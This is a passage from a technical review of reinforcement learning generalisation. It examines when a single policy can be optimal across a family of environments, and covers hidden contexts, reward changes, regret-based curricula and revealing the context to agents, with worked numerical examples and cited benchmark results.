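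Benjamins and colleagues compared different kinds of change on Pendulum, a simple task in which the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. They trained an agent on the standard version, then varied one property at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its usual value. The range of starting angles and velocities made little difference, but performance was much more sensitive to gravity, pole length, maximum speed and time-step length. This fits the analysis above, but it doesn't prove that the principle fails for these four properties. The agent had trained only with standard physics, so it may never have learned a policy that would have coped. Some settings also lower the best achievable return or make the task impossible.

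The same caution applies to the ranges in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a benchmark that can redraw properties such as pole length, mass and joint friction at the start of each episode. Its designers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained with default values would struggle under moderate changes and fail under extreme ones. This difficulty doesn't show whether one policy could do well across the ranges.

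### Rewards

A hidden goal is the most obvious way to break the principle, as when a robot is rewarded for walking left in one episode and right in the next. Benjamins and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent crosses an empty grid to a goal on its left or right. If the agent can't see the goal, every square between the two possible locations is a conflict state.

Some changes to the reward are harmless even when the agent isn't told about them. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, so the best actions stay the same. Adding a constant to the reward at each step is also harmless if all episodes have the same length. It can change the best actions if the agent can end an episode, because a large enough bonus per step makes it worthwhile to delay finishing the task.

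In other cases, the designer has to state the goal. Zhang and colleagues did so when they modified Thrower, a task in which a robot arm throws a ball into a box. Their version has five boxes, only one of which gives a reward, and the state includes a number that identifies the right one. The principle therefore holds with respect to the goal, but the task was much harder to learn. In the original, agents generalised to new goal locations after training on five or more seeds, but in the five-box version they still overfitted with 100. Kirk and colleagues point out that MDP Playground, another test suite, can change the reward function but cannot describe the change to the agent.

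Meta-World (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a target, and it can either show the agent the goal or hide it. Each observation contains 39 numbers, including the goal's three coordinates, which the software sets to zero to hide the goal. One of the benchmark's tests, ML1, hides the goal so that the agent has to learn its location from experience. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), who revised the benchmark in *Meta-World+*, explain that the agent observes the goal's location and a code for the task in multi-task learning, but not in meta-learning, where the aim is to adapt quickly to new tasks.

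The same robot and tasks can satisfy the principle for memoryless policies when the goal is visible and violate it when the goal is hidden. Hiding the goal is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure adaptation, but it would be a mistake to use the hidden-goal mode to judge policies that cannot adapt.

Tasks can still be hard to learn when the goal is visible. Yu and colleagues warn that differences in the size or structure of rewards can lead a learning algorithm to treat tasks as unrelated, even when they have the same optimal policy. McLean and colleagues compared two sets of reward functions that Meta-World has used. With the goals visible, a method called PaCo succeeded about 26% of the time on a set of ten tasks with the older rewards, and about 74% with newer rewards whose sizes are more similar across tasks. The newer rewards differ in other ways too, so size may not explain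 the whole improvement. But the principle cannot explain it, because a policy given the task code and the goal can be optimal on all the tasks at once with either set of rewards.

### Random seeds as environments

Simulators produce chance events with a pseudorandom number generator, whose entire output follows from a number called the seed. A researcher can therefore treat each seed as a separate, deterministic environment. Irpan and Song give this as an example where the principle holds, citing the study by Zhang and colleagues. They introduce it for any MDP whose randomness comes from such a generator, but their argument covers only tasks in which everything except the starting state is deterministic. In those tasks, the seed determines only where the episode begins, which the agent sees before it acts.

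If chance events also occur later in the episode, the argument breaks down. Suppose the agent bets on a number from 1 to 6, a die is rolled, and a correct bet pays 1. As a single random environment, the game has a best return of 1/6, and every bet is equally good. Now treat each seed $c$ as an environment of its own, and let $k(c)$ be the number that the die will show. The specialist for seed $c$ always bets on $k(c)$ and always wins. A policy that doesn't know the seed bets on number $a$ with some probability $\pi(a)$, and its average return over all seeds is

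$$\sum_{a=1}^{6} \pi(a)\, P\big(k(c) = a\big) = \sum_{a=1}^{6} \pi(a) \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Its optimality gap is therefore 5/6, although it plays as well as anyone could without seeing the future. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\max_{\pi} R_c(\pi)\big] \;\geq\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_c\big[R_c(\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the average return of clairvoyant specialists, and the right side is the best return in the original random environment.

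An agent with memory can exploit this during training. If there are only 200 training seeds and each episode has many bets, the first four rolls usually identify the seed, because there are 1,296 possible sequences of four rolls. The agent could then recall the remaining rolls and win every later bet. On new seeds, it would win only one bet in six.

Kirk and colleagues avoid the problem by convention. They acknowledge that one could treat a random environment as a family of deterministic ones, but assume instead that the seed is always drawn at random, because they consider this closer to the real world, where nobody controls chance events. The die game then counts as one environment with a best return of 1/6, and any bet is optimal. Irpan and Song concede that it may be subjective which randomness belongs within an environment and which distinguishes one environment from another.

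It is hard to say whether the principle holds in Procgen, because the level seed counts as context and sometimes determines more than the layout. In Chaser, a game resembling Ms. Pac-Man, the enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level seed. In Bossfight, the level generator fixes the boss's sequence of attacks. A player who knew the seed could prepare for moves that an ordinary player can't foresee. The principle may still hold formally, because the layout is often enough to identify the seed. A policy could in theory recognise each of the billions of possible levels and look up what the enemies will do next. Since nobody would want an agent to learn this, it would be cleaner to let the seed determine only the layout and to draw the enemies' decisions afresh in every episode.

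### Letting the agent see what it needs

Irpan and Song's informal rule for designers is that the policy should receive all the information needed to predict the optimal action. In CoinRun, a single screenshot doesn't show whether the player is rising or falling, and Cobbe and colleagues state that an agent must know its velocity to act optimally. In their main experiments they therefore painted two small squares in the corner of the image, one showing horizontal velocity and the other vertical. They also tried giving the agent several recent frames or a network with memory. Agents learned adequately with all three methods, but they learned fastest with the painted squares and generalised less well with the alternatives.

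The Procgen version of CoinRun no longer has the squares, which its designers say makes it significantly harder. By default, the agent also sees only the current frame and has no memory, so in every level it lacks some of the information it needs to act optimally, regardless of how the levels differ. This seems to matter little in most games. When Cobbe and colleagues gave Procgen agents four frames or a memory, the results were broadly similar to those of the default agents, with a few exceptions such as Jumper, where memory helped.

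Procgen shows other information on the screen. In Plunder, where the player fires at pirate ships, a picture in the corner shows the colour of the ships to hit. Jumper has a compass that points to the carrot the player must find, and Heist displays the keys the player has collected. The colour in Plunder is effectively a goal that changes between levels. Because the agent can see it, a new goal is another feature of the starting state, and Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying only starting states and observations. Some games also have a memory mode that deliberately hides information by showing only a small area around the player.

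CARL, a benchmark library by Benjamins and colleagues, lets researchers show the context to the agent or hide it. This choice matters a great deal because 99% of the library's 145 adjustable properties affect the dynamics.

Several recent benchmarks also explicitly control what information the agent gets. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) provides each game in two versions with the same underlying dynamics, one fully observed and the other partially observed, so researchers can measure the effect of hiding information without changing the task. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) hid parts of the state, the reward or a change in the dynamics from agents that had to perform new tasks without further training. Agents with memory did better than those without.

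What an agent needs to observe depends on what varies between environments. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained models to predict the effects of actions in one room of a simulated four-room building, then tested them in the other rooms. They compared models given the agent's position and direction, its distances to nearby obstacles, or both. In new rooms, predictions from position and direction became much worse, those from distances worsened far less, and the combination fell in between. Position alone doesn't reveal where the obstacles are in a new layout, where the same coordinates may put the agent in front of a wall instead of a clear path. Distances reveal the wall, but an agent looking for a particular place may also need to know its own position. Mesbah and Wu measured prediction errors, not rewards, so this is only indirect evidence about optimal actions.

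*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) offers a more direct check. It calls a benchmark memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state do better than agents with less, all else being roughly equal. If agents do better when a designer reveals the goal or the strength of gravity, that information probably matters for choosing actions. If they do no better, that is weaker evidence that the information doesn't matter, because the agents may have failed to learn to use it.

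## What happens to measures of generalisation when no single policy is optimal?

When a family of environments has no jointly optimal policy, a researcher can still compute a training average, a test average and a generalisation gap, but they are harder to interpret. For example, suppose an agent chooses once among three actions without knowing which of two contexts it is in. Action A gives a reward of 1 in context 1 and 0 in context 2, B does the reverse, and C gives 0.6 in both.

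| Action | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average with equal weights | Average if 14 of 20 environments have context 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the contexts are weighted equally, C has the highest average reward, even though it isn't the best action in any context. Randomising between A and B does worse, averaging only 0.5.

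### The best policy depends on the weights

Let $p$ be the share of environments with context 1. Then A averages $p$, B averages $1-p$ and C always averages 0.6. A is best if $p$ is above 0.6, B is best if $p$ is below 0.4, and C is best in between. The best policy therefore depends on $p$, even if the two contexts themselves stay the same.

The principle of unchanged optimality rules this out. Suppose π is jointly optimal and give each environment any weight $w_c \geq 0$. Then for every other policy π′

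$$\sum_c w_c R_c(\pi) = \sum_c w_c R^*_c \;\geq\; \sum_c w_c R_c(\pi')$$

so π has the best average under every weighting. The converse also holds for a finite family. A policy that is best under every weighting is best when all the weight is on one environment, and this is true for each environment in turn. (Strictly, this makes it the best of the allowed policies in each environment.)

When the principle fails, someone has to choose how much weight to give each context. In Grand-Clément's terms, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in both contexts and better in one. He proves that maximising a weighted average with positive weights always yields a Pareto optimal policy. This rules out policies that are not Pareto optimal but gives no reason to prefer A to C. The designer of a benchmark chooses the weights by choosing the distribution of contexts,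 perhaps without intending to.

### Reading the scores

Suppose the two contexts are equally likely, but by chance 14 of the 20 training environments have context 1. A method that maximises the training average will pick A, which scores 0.7 in training and 0.5 on the test distribution, a generalisation gap of 0.2. A is the best policy in training but not on the test distribution, where C would have scored 0.6.

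The training set favours A or B whenever at least 13 of the 20 environments share a context, which happens in about 26% of draws. Averaged over all draws, the gap of the best training policy is about 0.05. With 200 training environments, the training set favours the wrong policy in only about 0.4% of draws.

The gap shrinks as training environments are added, just as it would with overfitting. In one sense the policy has overfitted, because it has fitted the accidental proportions of the sample, but it has memorised nothing about individual environments. With the same 20 training environments, a policy that could see the context would choose A in context 1 and B in context 2, score 1 everywhere and have no gap. The gap of 0.2 therefore comes from missing information at least as much as from a small sample.

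A gap of zero does not show that an agent performs well either. An agent that always chooses C has no gap, yet it loses 0.4 in every environment.

The test score also has no obvious maximum to compare it with. Specialists average 1 on the test distribution, but no policy that can't observe the context can average more than 0.6. A test score of 0.5 is therefore half of the specialists' average, but 83% of the best score the agent could have achieved.

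To keep these two ceilings apart, it helps to split the optimality gap. The shortfall from the best return in a single environment is called regret, so the optimality gap is average regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove an identity that amounts to adding and subtracting the average return of the best allowed policy:

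$$\mathbb{E}_c[R^*_c] - J(\pi) = \Big(\max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi') - J(\pi)\Big) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_c[R^*_c] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi')\Big)$$

The first bracket is what the agent loses by not having the best allowed policy. The second is irreducible regret, which no allowed policy can avoid. For A the split is 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4. Better training could recover only the 0.1. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues take $R^*_c$ to be the best return of any allowed policy in environment $c$. That makes no difference here, because the agent is allowed to choose A always or B always.)

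In practice, researchers seldom know either part. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated robots with default physics, then tested them in 100 environments where two physical properties, such as mass or friction, had been scaled by factors between 0.1 and 3. The policies received only the robot's current state as input. A standard agent did much worse in the test environments than in training, which Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

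They also tried a method that adjusts the training reward until the policy scores well in separate validation environments. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the standard agent averaged 622 in the test environments and the new method averaged 1,674. Both policies have the same inputs, so roughly 1,050 points of the standard agent's shortfall must have been avoidable. This gives some support to the diagnosis of overfitting. But the main comparison is between training methods and doesn't include specialists for each test environment, so it doesn't show how far 1,674 is from either ceiling.

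### Memorisation and the averaging of optima

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* predicts a more dramatic effect when each training environment has a different optimal policy. According to Irpan and Song, learning first settles on a policy that is optimal in a few environments and ignores the rest. As the number of environments grows, learning moves towards an average of the incompatible optima, which performs poorly. The generalisation gap drops sharply at a point that depends on the shape of the training objective as a function of the neural network's parameters. They conclude that such a benchmark becomes more like a test of memorisation.

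They give neither a proof nor an experiment for this account, and some parts of it are much better supported than others. If the principle fails, then by definition no policy is optimal in every environment. The training set with 14 environments of one kind proves that the training optimum can differ from the test optimum. It is also easy to prove that the training averages of A, B and C approach their true averages as the number of independently drawn environments grows, so C eventually has the highest training average.

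The best compromise need not resemble an average of the optimal policies, and how badly it performs depends on the family. C, for example, is not an average of A and B, which would be a coin flip that scores 0.5. Similarly, if a car must steer left around an obstacle in one context and right in the other, the average of the two policies drives straight into the obstacle, whereas a policy that maximises average return would commit to one side or brake. The order in which a network learns and the sharp drop in the gap are conjectures about training.

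Irpan and Song claim that when the principle fails, the best training policy no longer matches the desired one. This is a little too strong, because the two can still match. If each context occurs in 10 of the 20 training environments, C is best in both training and test. The principle guarantees that at least one of the best policies in training is also best in test. If the contexts are split 14 to 6, there is no such policy, because A is the only optimum in training and C is the only optimum in test.

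The mismatch matters for theory because many analyses assume that training finds an optimum and then reason about that optimum, which here would be A. Irpan and Song regard the practical success of benchmarks that ignore the principle as a bet on the limits of optimisation procedures and the regularity between environments. They concede that a good average may be enough in practice. This fits the example, where a user who is content with 0.6 in either context has no reason to mind that C is optimal in neither.

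### An experiment with 64 pole lengths

Benjamins and colleagues measured an optimality gap on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. They drew 64 pole lengths between half and one and a half times the standard length, and trained one general agent on all of them in rotation without revealing the length. They also trained 64 specialists, one per pole, and used their returns to estimate the best achievable return. They tested each agent for 10 episodes on every pole it had trained with. The experiment doesn't measure a generalisation gap because it includes no new poles.

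The general agent scored at least 30 points less than the specialists, whether measured by mean, median or an average that leaves out extreme runs. It also finished about 40% fewer episodes. The gap was smaller on Pendulum.

Because CartPole caps the score, a single policy that is optimal for all 64 poles may well exist. The general agent may have failed to find it, since it had to divide its training among 64 poles while each specialist trained on one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that no single policy can balance them all.

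The paper's other experiments suggest that difficulty in training is at least part of the explanation. When both pole length and gravity varied on CartPole, agents without the context did much better than agents that received it. Missing information can't explain that result, because an agent that receives the context could ignore it. To settle the question, someone would have to find a single controller that balances all 64 poles or prove that none exists.

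Benjamins and colleagues expect the optimality gap to grow as the range of contexts widens. This is plausible, but the average gap does not always grow. Adding environments in which A, B and C all yield a reward of 1 would lower the average, because C loses 0.4 only in the original two. Adding environments can never lower the smallest achievable worst-case regret, however.

### Average, worst case or regret

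Anyone who accepts a compromise has to decide what makes one compromise better than another. There are three common goals:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_c[R_c(\pi)], \qquad \max_{\pi} \min_c R_c(\pi), \qquad \min_{\pi} \max_c \big(R^*_c - R_c(\pi)\big)$$

A policy can be chosen to maximise average performance across environments, to maximise worst-case performance, or to minimise the largest regret in any environment (minimax regret). A policy that is optimal in every environment achieves all three goals. When no such policy exists, the goals can conflict.

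With equal weights, C satisfies all three goals. It has the highest average, guarantees 0.6, and never has a regret above 0.4. If 90% of environments have context 1, A has the highest average, 0.9. C still satisfies the other two goals because they don't depend on how common each context is.

If we add a context in which every action gives zero reward, the worst case is 0 for every policy, so that goal no longer distinguishes between A, B and C. Minimax regret still selects C, because every policy has zero regret in the new context. But regret depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards in context 2 were ten times larger, the largest regrets of A, B and C would be 10, 1 and 4. Minimax regret would then select B of the three actions, although B gets no reward in context 1.

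*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives an example that shows a further difference between the goals. In two environments, the first action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the environments are weighted equally, every policy has an average reward of 1/2. Maximising the worst-case reward requires always taking the first action. Minimising the maximum regret requires choosing each action with probability 1/2, which limits regret to 1/4, whereas always taking the same action can lead to a regret of 1/2.

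Under both worst-case goals, a policy can also be optimal even though it misses reward it could have earned without lowering its worst-case result. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best guaranteed return is 1. Some policies that achieve it earn 1 in the second environment and others earn 2, but they all rank equally under the goal.

### When a curriculum pursues regret

In unsupervised environment design, a teacher program selects the environments in which a student program trains. Many teachers look for environments where the student's regret is high, because this rules out tasks the student has mastered and tasks that are impossible. If the two reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the student has a minimax regret policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives the usual guarantee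 that, under certain conditions on the rewards, such a student can solve every solvable environment.

With A, B and C, the guarantee is much weaker. If the student chooses A, the teacher switches to context 2. The student then learns B, and the teacher switches back to context 1. They can settle only when the student chooses C and the teacher selects context 1 between 40% and 60% of the time. If context 1 makes up 90% of the environments in which the agent will work, an agent trained this way earns 0.6 when it could have averaged 0.9.

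*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. It shows that changing the proportions is harmless if the agent's experience so far identifies the context and the curriculum includes every possible context. The proportions matter when the agent has to act while still uncertain about the context.

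One of their experiments closely resembles the A/B/C choice. An agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time, but the banana has the higher expected reward, 3.0 against 2.1. When a curriculum selected high-regret environments, the proportion of correct apples swung back and forth, and the agent performed worst. Training on random environments kept the right proportion but gave little help with the long routes, and average return levelled off at about 1. The agent did best when the curriculum chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at its true frequency.

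That remedy gives up control of the hidden context, which can be a disadvantage when the agent needs practice with rare conditions. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose the hidden context but trains the agent on simulated rewards and next states that match the true probabilities given what the agent has seen. In the example, the agent would still learn that A is the better choice, however often the curriculum presented context 2.

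Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR on a racing game with invisible black ice, which was usually rare. Under realistic conditions, the ordinary regret curriculum averaged 543, against 581 for random environments and 616 for SAMPLR. With ice on 40% of the track, the scores were 43, 95 and 195, respectively. Although the regret curriculum is meant to favour difficult environments, its agent encountered less ice in training than the agent trained on random ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on clear tracks because more reward was available there. SAMPLR requires the true distribution of the hidden context and a simulator that it can reset to any state.

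Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound how much a minimax regret policy can lose in this way. If the student can see everything relevant, a policy within ε of minimax regret is within ε of the best average on any distribution over the same environments. If it can't, the bound grows by the difference between the minimax regret and the irreducible regret of the distribution where the policy will be used. In the 90% case, these regrets are 0.4 and 0.1, so the bound allows a loss of 0.3, which is what C loses.

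Irreducible regret can also prevent learning in other environments. Suppose the family includes a third environment that the student can recognise, where a new action D gives a reward of 0.3 and the others give 0. Regret there is at most 0.3, but regret in contexts 1 and 2 can't fall below 0.4. The teacher therefore keeps choosing contexts 1 and 2, where the student has nothing left to learn, and the student may never discover D.

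Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. In their simplest test, each environment at first had a distinct observation, so one policy could be optimal in all of them, and a teacher that selected environments with high regret brought regret to zero everywhere. When they made pairs of environments look identical, the teacher soon selected only the pair with the highest regret, and the student did not reach its best possible performance in the others.

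The same thing happened in larger tasks. In one, the teacher could choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped mazes in which the student couldn't see which side the goal was on. The teacher almost always chose the T-shaped ones, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. It trained almost entirely with the answer hidden, and it still pulled levers more or less at random when the answer was visible.

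The proposed solution, ReMiDi, runs the regret game in rounds. After each round it preserves the student's behaviour in situations that can arise in the environments already selected, and searches for high regret among environments that the student can distinguish from them. In theory, this keeps the original worst-case guarantee and never worsens the largest regret among the remaining environments. In experiments, ReMiDi solved the visible-lever task perfectly, and a simulated four-legged robot trained with it scored 257, compared with −50 under the ordinary regret curriculum. But the method requires knowing which experiences are possible in which environments.

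Beukman and colleagues say they designed their experiments to contain irreducible regret. Stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well everywhere and partly because practical methods estimate regret only roughly. They expect stagnation to matter more as these estimates improve and environments become more complex.

Some newer curricula, including the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), replace regret with learnability, which favours tasks that the student solves sometimes but not reliably. A common score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the student's chance of success, which peaks at $p = 1/2$. Learnability alone doesn't solve the problem of hidden contexts. If C's reward of 0.6 is the average from a 60% chance of receiving 1, its learnability score is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25,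 even though the student can't improve on C without learning more about the context.

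## Does telling the agent which environment it is in restore the principle?

If the principle fails because one situation calls for different actions in different environments, the obvious remedy is to tell the agent which environment it is in. The simplest way, which Irpan and Song describe in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, is state augmentation. The designer appends the context to the state, so the agent observes the pair $(s,c)$ instead of $s$ alone. A single transition function and a single reward function then cover the whole family:

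$$P\big((s',c') \mid (s,c),a\big) = P^{c}(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[c'=c], \qquad r\big((s,c),a\big)=r^{c}(s,a)$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[c'=c]$ equals 1 if the context stays the same and 0 otherwise, so an episode that starts on the Moon stays on the Moon.

The family is now one ordinary MDP whose starting state includes the context. Environments that differ only in their starting states have no conflict states, so a jointly optimal policy exists as long as the agent sees the rest of the state. This is the easy half of Benjamins and colleagues' theorem, in which the policy looks up the specialist for $c$ and copies it. For the motor that has to hold up a weight of mass $m$, the look-up reduces to pushing with force $mc$, where $c$ is the strength of gravity, which is right on both the Earth and the Moon.

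Irpan and Song call the option "conceptual but impractical". It depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a simulator than outside one.

### What the guarantee assumes

The context has to be complete. If the designer reveals gravity but the mass also varies, the agent still can't compute the right force. The context also has to be correct, and available whenever someone tests or uses the agent. Benjamins and colleagues assume in their theory that a context given to the agent is fully observable and true. That is reasonable for a simulator, but a robot on an unfamiliar floor has no direct reading of the friction. If a faulty sensor reports gravity as 8.8 m/s² when it is 9.8 m/s², the motor pushes too weakly and the weight accelerates downwards at 1 m/s².

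Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, a framework for agents built on large language models, bound the cost of such errors for a single decision. Let η be the probability that the agent has the wrong context, and let Δ be the largest loss it can suffer by taking the action that would have been best in some other context. An agent that always acts on the context it believes in then loses at most

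$$\eta\,\Delta$$

on average, compared with an agent that knows the truth. It loses nothing when its belief is right, and at most Δ when it is wrong.

In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, where the two contexts are equally likely, suppose the agent learns the context from a signal that is wrong 10% of the time. It averages 0.9 by trusting the signal. This is far better than the 0.6 it could get without the signal, but the principle still strictly fails because a specialist earns 1. If the signal is wrong between 40% and 60% of the time, the agent does best to ignore it and choose C.

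The policy class must also contain the look-up policy. Suppose both mass and gravity vary and the agent sees both. The right force is their product, $mg$, which is a curved function of the two inputs. Many neural networks compute functions made of flat pieces, so they can approximate this product closely but never match it exactly. Benad and colleagues prove that such networks, when they receive the context as an extra input, can't exactly represent certain policies in which the context multiplies other quantities. They propose using a hypernetwork instead, which is a network that uses the context to generate some of the policy network's weights.

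*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) gives an example with a more severe gap. As a number describing the task increases, the best action switches back and forth $2|A|$ times, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial of degree below $|A|$ in that number can't switch often enough, so no amount of training data makes it optimal. The dynamics and rewards are simple. A planner that learns them and computes the best action when it needs one avoids the problem, but uses more computation at test time.

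### Does a label make the principle trivial?

One objection to state augmentation is that it can make any family of environments satisfy the principle. A designer only has to give each environment an arbitrary number and show that number to the agent. In the die game, showing the agent the seed closes the optimality gap, because some policy maps every seed to the winning bet, but it doesn't make the game a better test of anything. The principle therefore seems too weak to separate good benchmarks from bad ones.

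A label may even do harm, because the agent can use it to recall memorised solutions. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) analyse agents trained on a fixed set of levels. They show that a policy that identifies its level and exploits everything it knows about that level is optimal in training but may be suboptimal on new levels. They compare such a policy to a speedrunner, who can take a running jump knowing that there is no hazard at the landing spot.

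Their agents received no labels, but they could recognise a level by its background or by a feature such as two enemies before the first platform. In CoinRun, where reaching the coin pays 10, an agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 in training and 7.47 on new levels. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 in training and 9.05 on new levels. On the 500 levels, it took about five more steps per level than the first agent, in episodes of roughly 45 to 50 steps. This is consistent with more cautious play, though the difference varied a lot between levels. With a visible label, the first agent would not have had to learn to recognise each level.

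The objection is logically correct. The principle requires only that a perfect policy exists, which is easy to satisfy once the agent knows the context. The agent may still learn nothing from a finite number of training environments about how that policy behaves elsewhere. To learn this, it needs a context that describes the environment in terms that keep their meaning in unseen environments, rather than one that merely labels it. Benjamins and colleagues point out that a random seed carries no semantic information about the environment it produces. The seed determines the level completely, but only someone who can run the level generator could make use of that.

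One way to tell labels from descriptions is to imagine shuffling them. If someone randomly reassigned the numbers of 200 Procgen levels before training, the agent would be no worse off, because the numbers didn't describe the levels. If someone shuffled the gravity values of 200 simulated worlds, the agent could still memorise a gait for each value, but it could no longer use the values to generalise to new worlds, for example by inferring that a gravity of 5 calls for something between the gaits for 4 and 6.

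A context can help an agent generalise even if it looks like a meaningless label. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents on 16 computer-generated Super Mario levels and gave some of the agents the array of random noise from which the generator had built each level. Agents with and without the noise did almost equally well in training, but those with it got further on 16 new levels. Presumably the noise helped because parts of the array correspond to parts of the level, whereas a seed's digits do not.

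### How much is the context worth?

Whether labelled or described, the context is useful only if it changes what the agent should do. Pei and colleagues turn this into a quantity. Let the risk of a policy be its expected loss, and let $o$ be everything the agent observes apart from the context. The value of environmental conditioning is the lowest risk achievable without the context minus the lowest risk achievable with it:

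$$H = \inf_{\pi(a\mid o)} \mathbb{E}[\ell(o,c,a)] \;-\; \inf_{\pi(a\mid o,c)} \mathbb{E}[\ell(o,c,a)]$$

$H$ can't be negative, because a policy that receives the context can ignore it. It is positive if the agent sometimes observes something compatible with several contexts and no single action is best in all of them. It is zero when one action is best in every context compatible with the observation, including when the observation identifies the context.

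Stated in terms of returns, $H$ is the irreducible regret of the best policy that doesn't see the context. It is therefore zero exactly when the principle already holds without the context (leaving aside contexts of probability zero, and assuming that some policy attains the best average). This makes $H$ a measure of how badly the principle fails, and not just whether it does. For A, B and C, if a share $p$ of environments has context 1, it is

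$$H = 1 - \max(p,\, 1-p,\, 0.6) = \min(1-p,\, p,\, 0.4)$$

Knowing the context is worth 0.4 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.1 when $p = 0.9$, so a hidden context that matters a lot in rare environments can have a low average value.

Without C, knowing the context would raise the agent's expected reward by 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives an equivalent example. The action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if they differ.

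Pei and colleagues' system keeps two sets of written rules, one for facts about the environment and one for advice on how to act. When two pieces of advice contradict each other, it looks for a hidden condition that determines when each applies, and rewrites them as a single conditional rule. On 892 tasks from five domains, keeping facts and advice separate raised the success rate from 91.6% to 94.6%. Most of the gain came from warehouse inspection, where success rose from 66.9% to 81.3%, and in another domain it fell slightly. The uneven results fit the idea that conditioning helps more in some environments than in others. But the experiment compares two ways of storing knowledge, not agents with and without the context, so it doesn't measure $H$.

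Benad and colleagues' benchmark comes closer. On tasks where they judged that one policy could do well in all contexts, agents that saw the context and agents that didn't both scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with conflicting contexts, such as reversed motors, agents that saw the context scored 0.74 and those that didn't scored 0.41. The contrast partly comes from how they sorted the tasks into the two groups, but the gap of 0.33 still shows how much a conflict can lower the score when the agent can't see the context. How the context entered the network mattered less. A method that used a hypernetwork scored 0.75 and 0.77 on the two groups, against 0.71 and 0.74 for appending the context to the observation.

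### Visible and hidden context in CARL

The most direct comparisons come from Benjamins and colleagues' experiments with CARL, which used plain state augmentation. One version appended every adjustable property to the state, and another appended only the property that varied.

On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, agents that saw the context learned faster and more steadily and reached a higher final score when the viscosity of the robot's surroundings ranged from 1 to 2.5 times the default. Agents without the context failed much more often on 200 test contexts. Only the agents that received viscosity alone avoided a large drop in overall test performance, so the extra constants given to others seem to have been a distraction. These results come from only five training runs per method.

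On Pendulum, with the pole's length varying from 1 to 2.2 times the default, 20 runs per method showed no meaningful difference in average performance. Agents that saw the length did better at some unseen lengths, and agents that didn't see it did far better at others. Length is not irrelevant to the task. In the simulator's equations, the angular acceleration of a pole with length $l$ and mass $m$ at angle $\theta$ is

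$$-\frac{3g}{2l}\sin(\theta+\pi) + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u$$

where $u$ is the torque. Setting this to zero shows that the torque needed to hold the pole still at a given angle is proportional to its length. So either the right torque makes little difference to the total reward, or the agents failed to exploit what they were told. Some runs never found a reasonable policy at all, which happened often when the agent received every property.

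On CartPole, the results depended on which properties varied. When the pole's length and the time between control decisions varied, agents with and without context both did fairly well within the training range and some way beyond it, though those with context handled long intervals better. (The paper lists length and gravity as the values shown to these agents, which may be a mistake, since gravity did not vary.) When length and gravity both varied, the agents without context did much better than those with it. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that the two effects cancel out, so the agent doesn't need to know either value. This is partly plausible, because the rate at which a pole topples depends mainly on the ratio of gravity to length. But when the two vary independently, their effects offset each other in some environments and compound each other in others. Cancellation would also explain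 only why context adds little, not why agents do worse when they see it.

Neither kind of agent coped reliably with new combinations of familiar values, let alone with values outside the training range. Benjamins and colleagues also found that good training settings, such as the learning rate, were sometimes harder to find when the context was visible. These results don't contradict the guarantee, which is about which policies exist rather than whether training finds them. Appending the context adds a better policy to the class but also makes the learning problem larger.

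Biedenkapp, a co-author of the CARL paper, concludes that appending the context to an agent's observations is "no silver bullet". He points to more promising results from feeding the context into the internal representation of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Agents trained this way generalised better beyond their training range than agents given the appended context.

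### Contexts that never occurred in training

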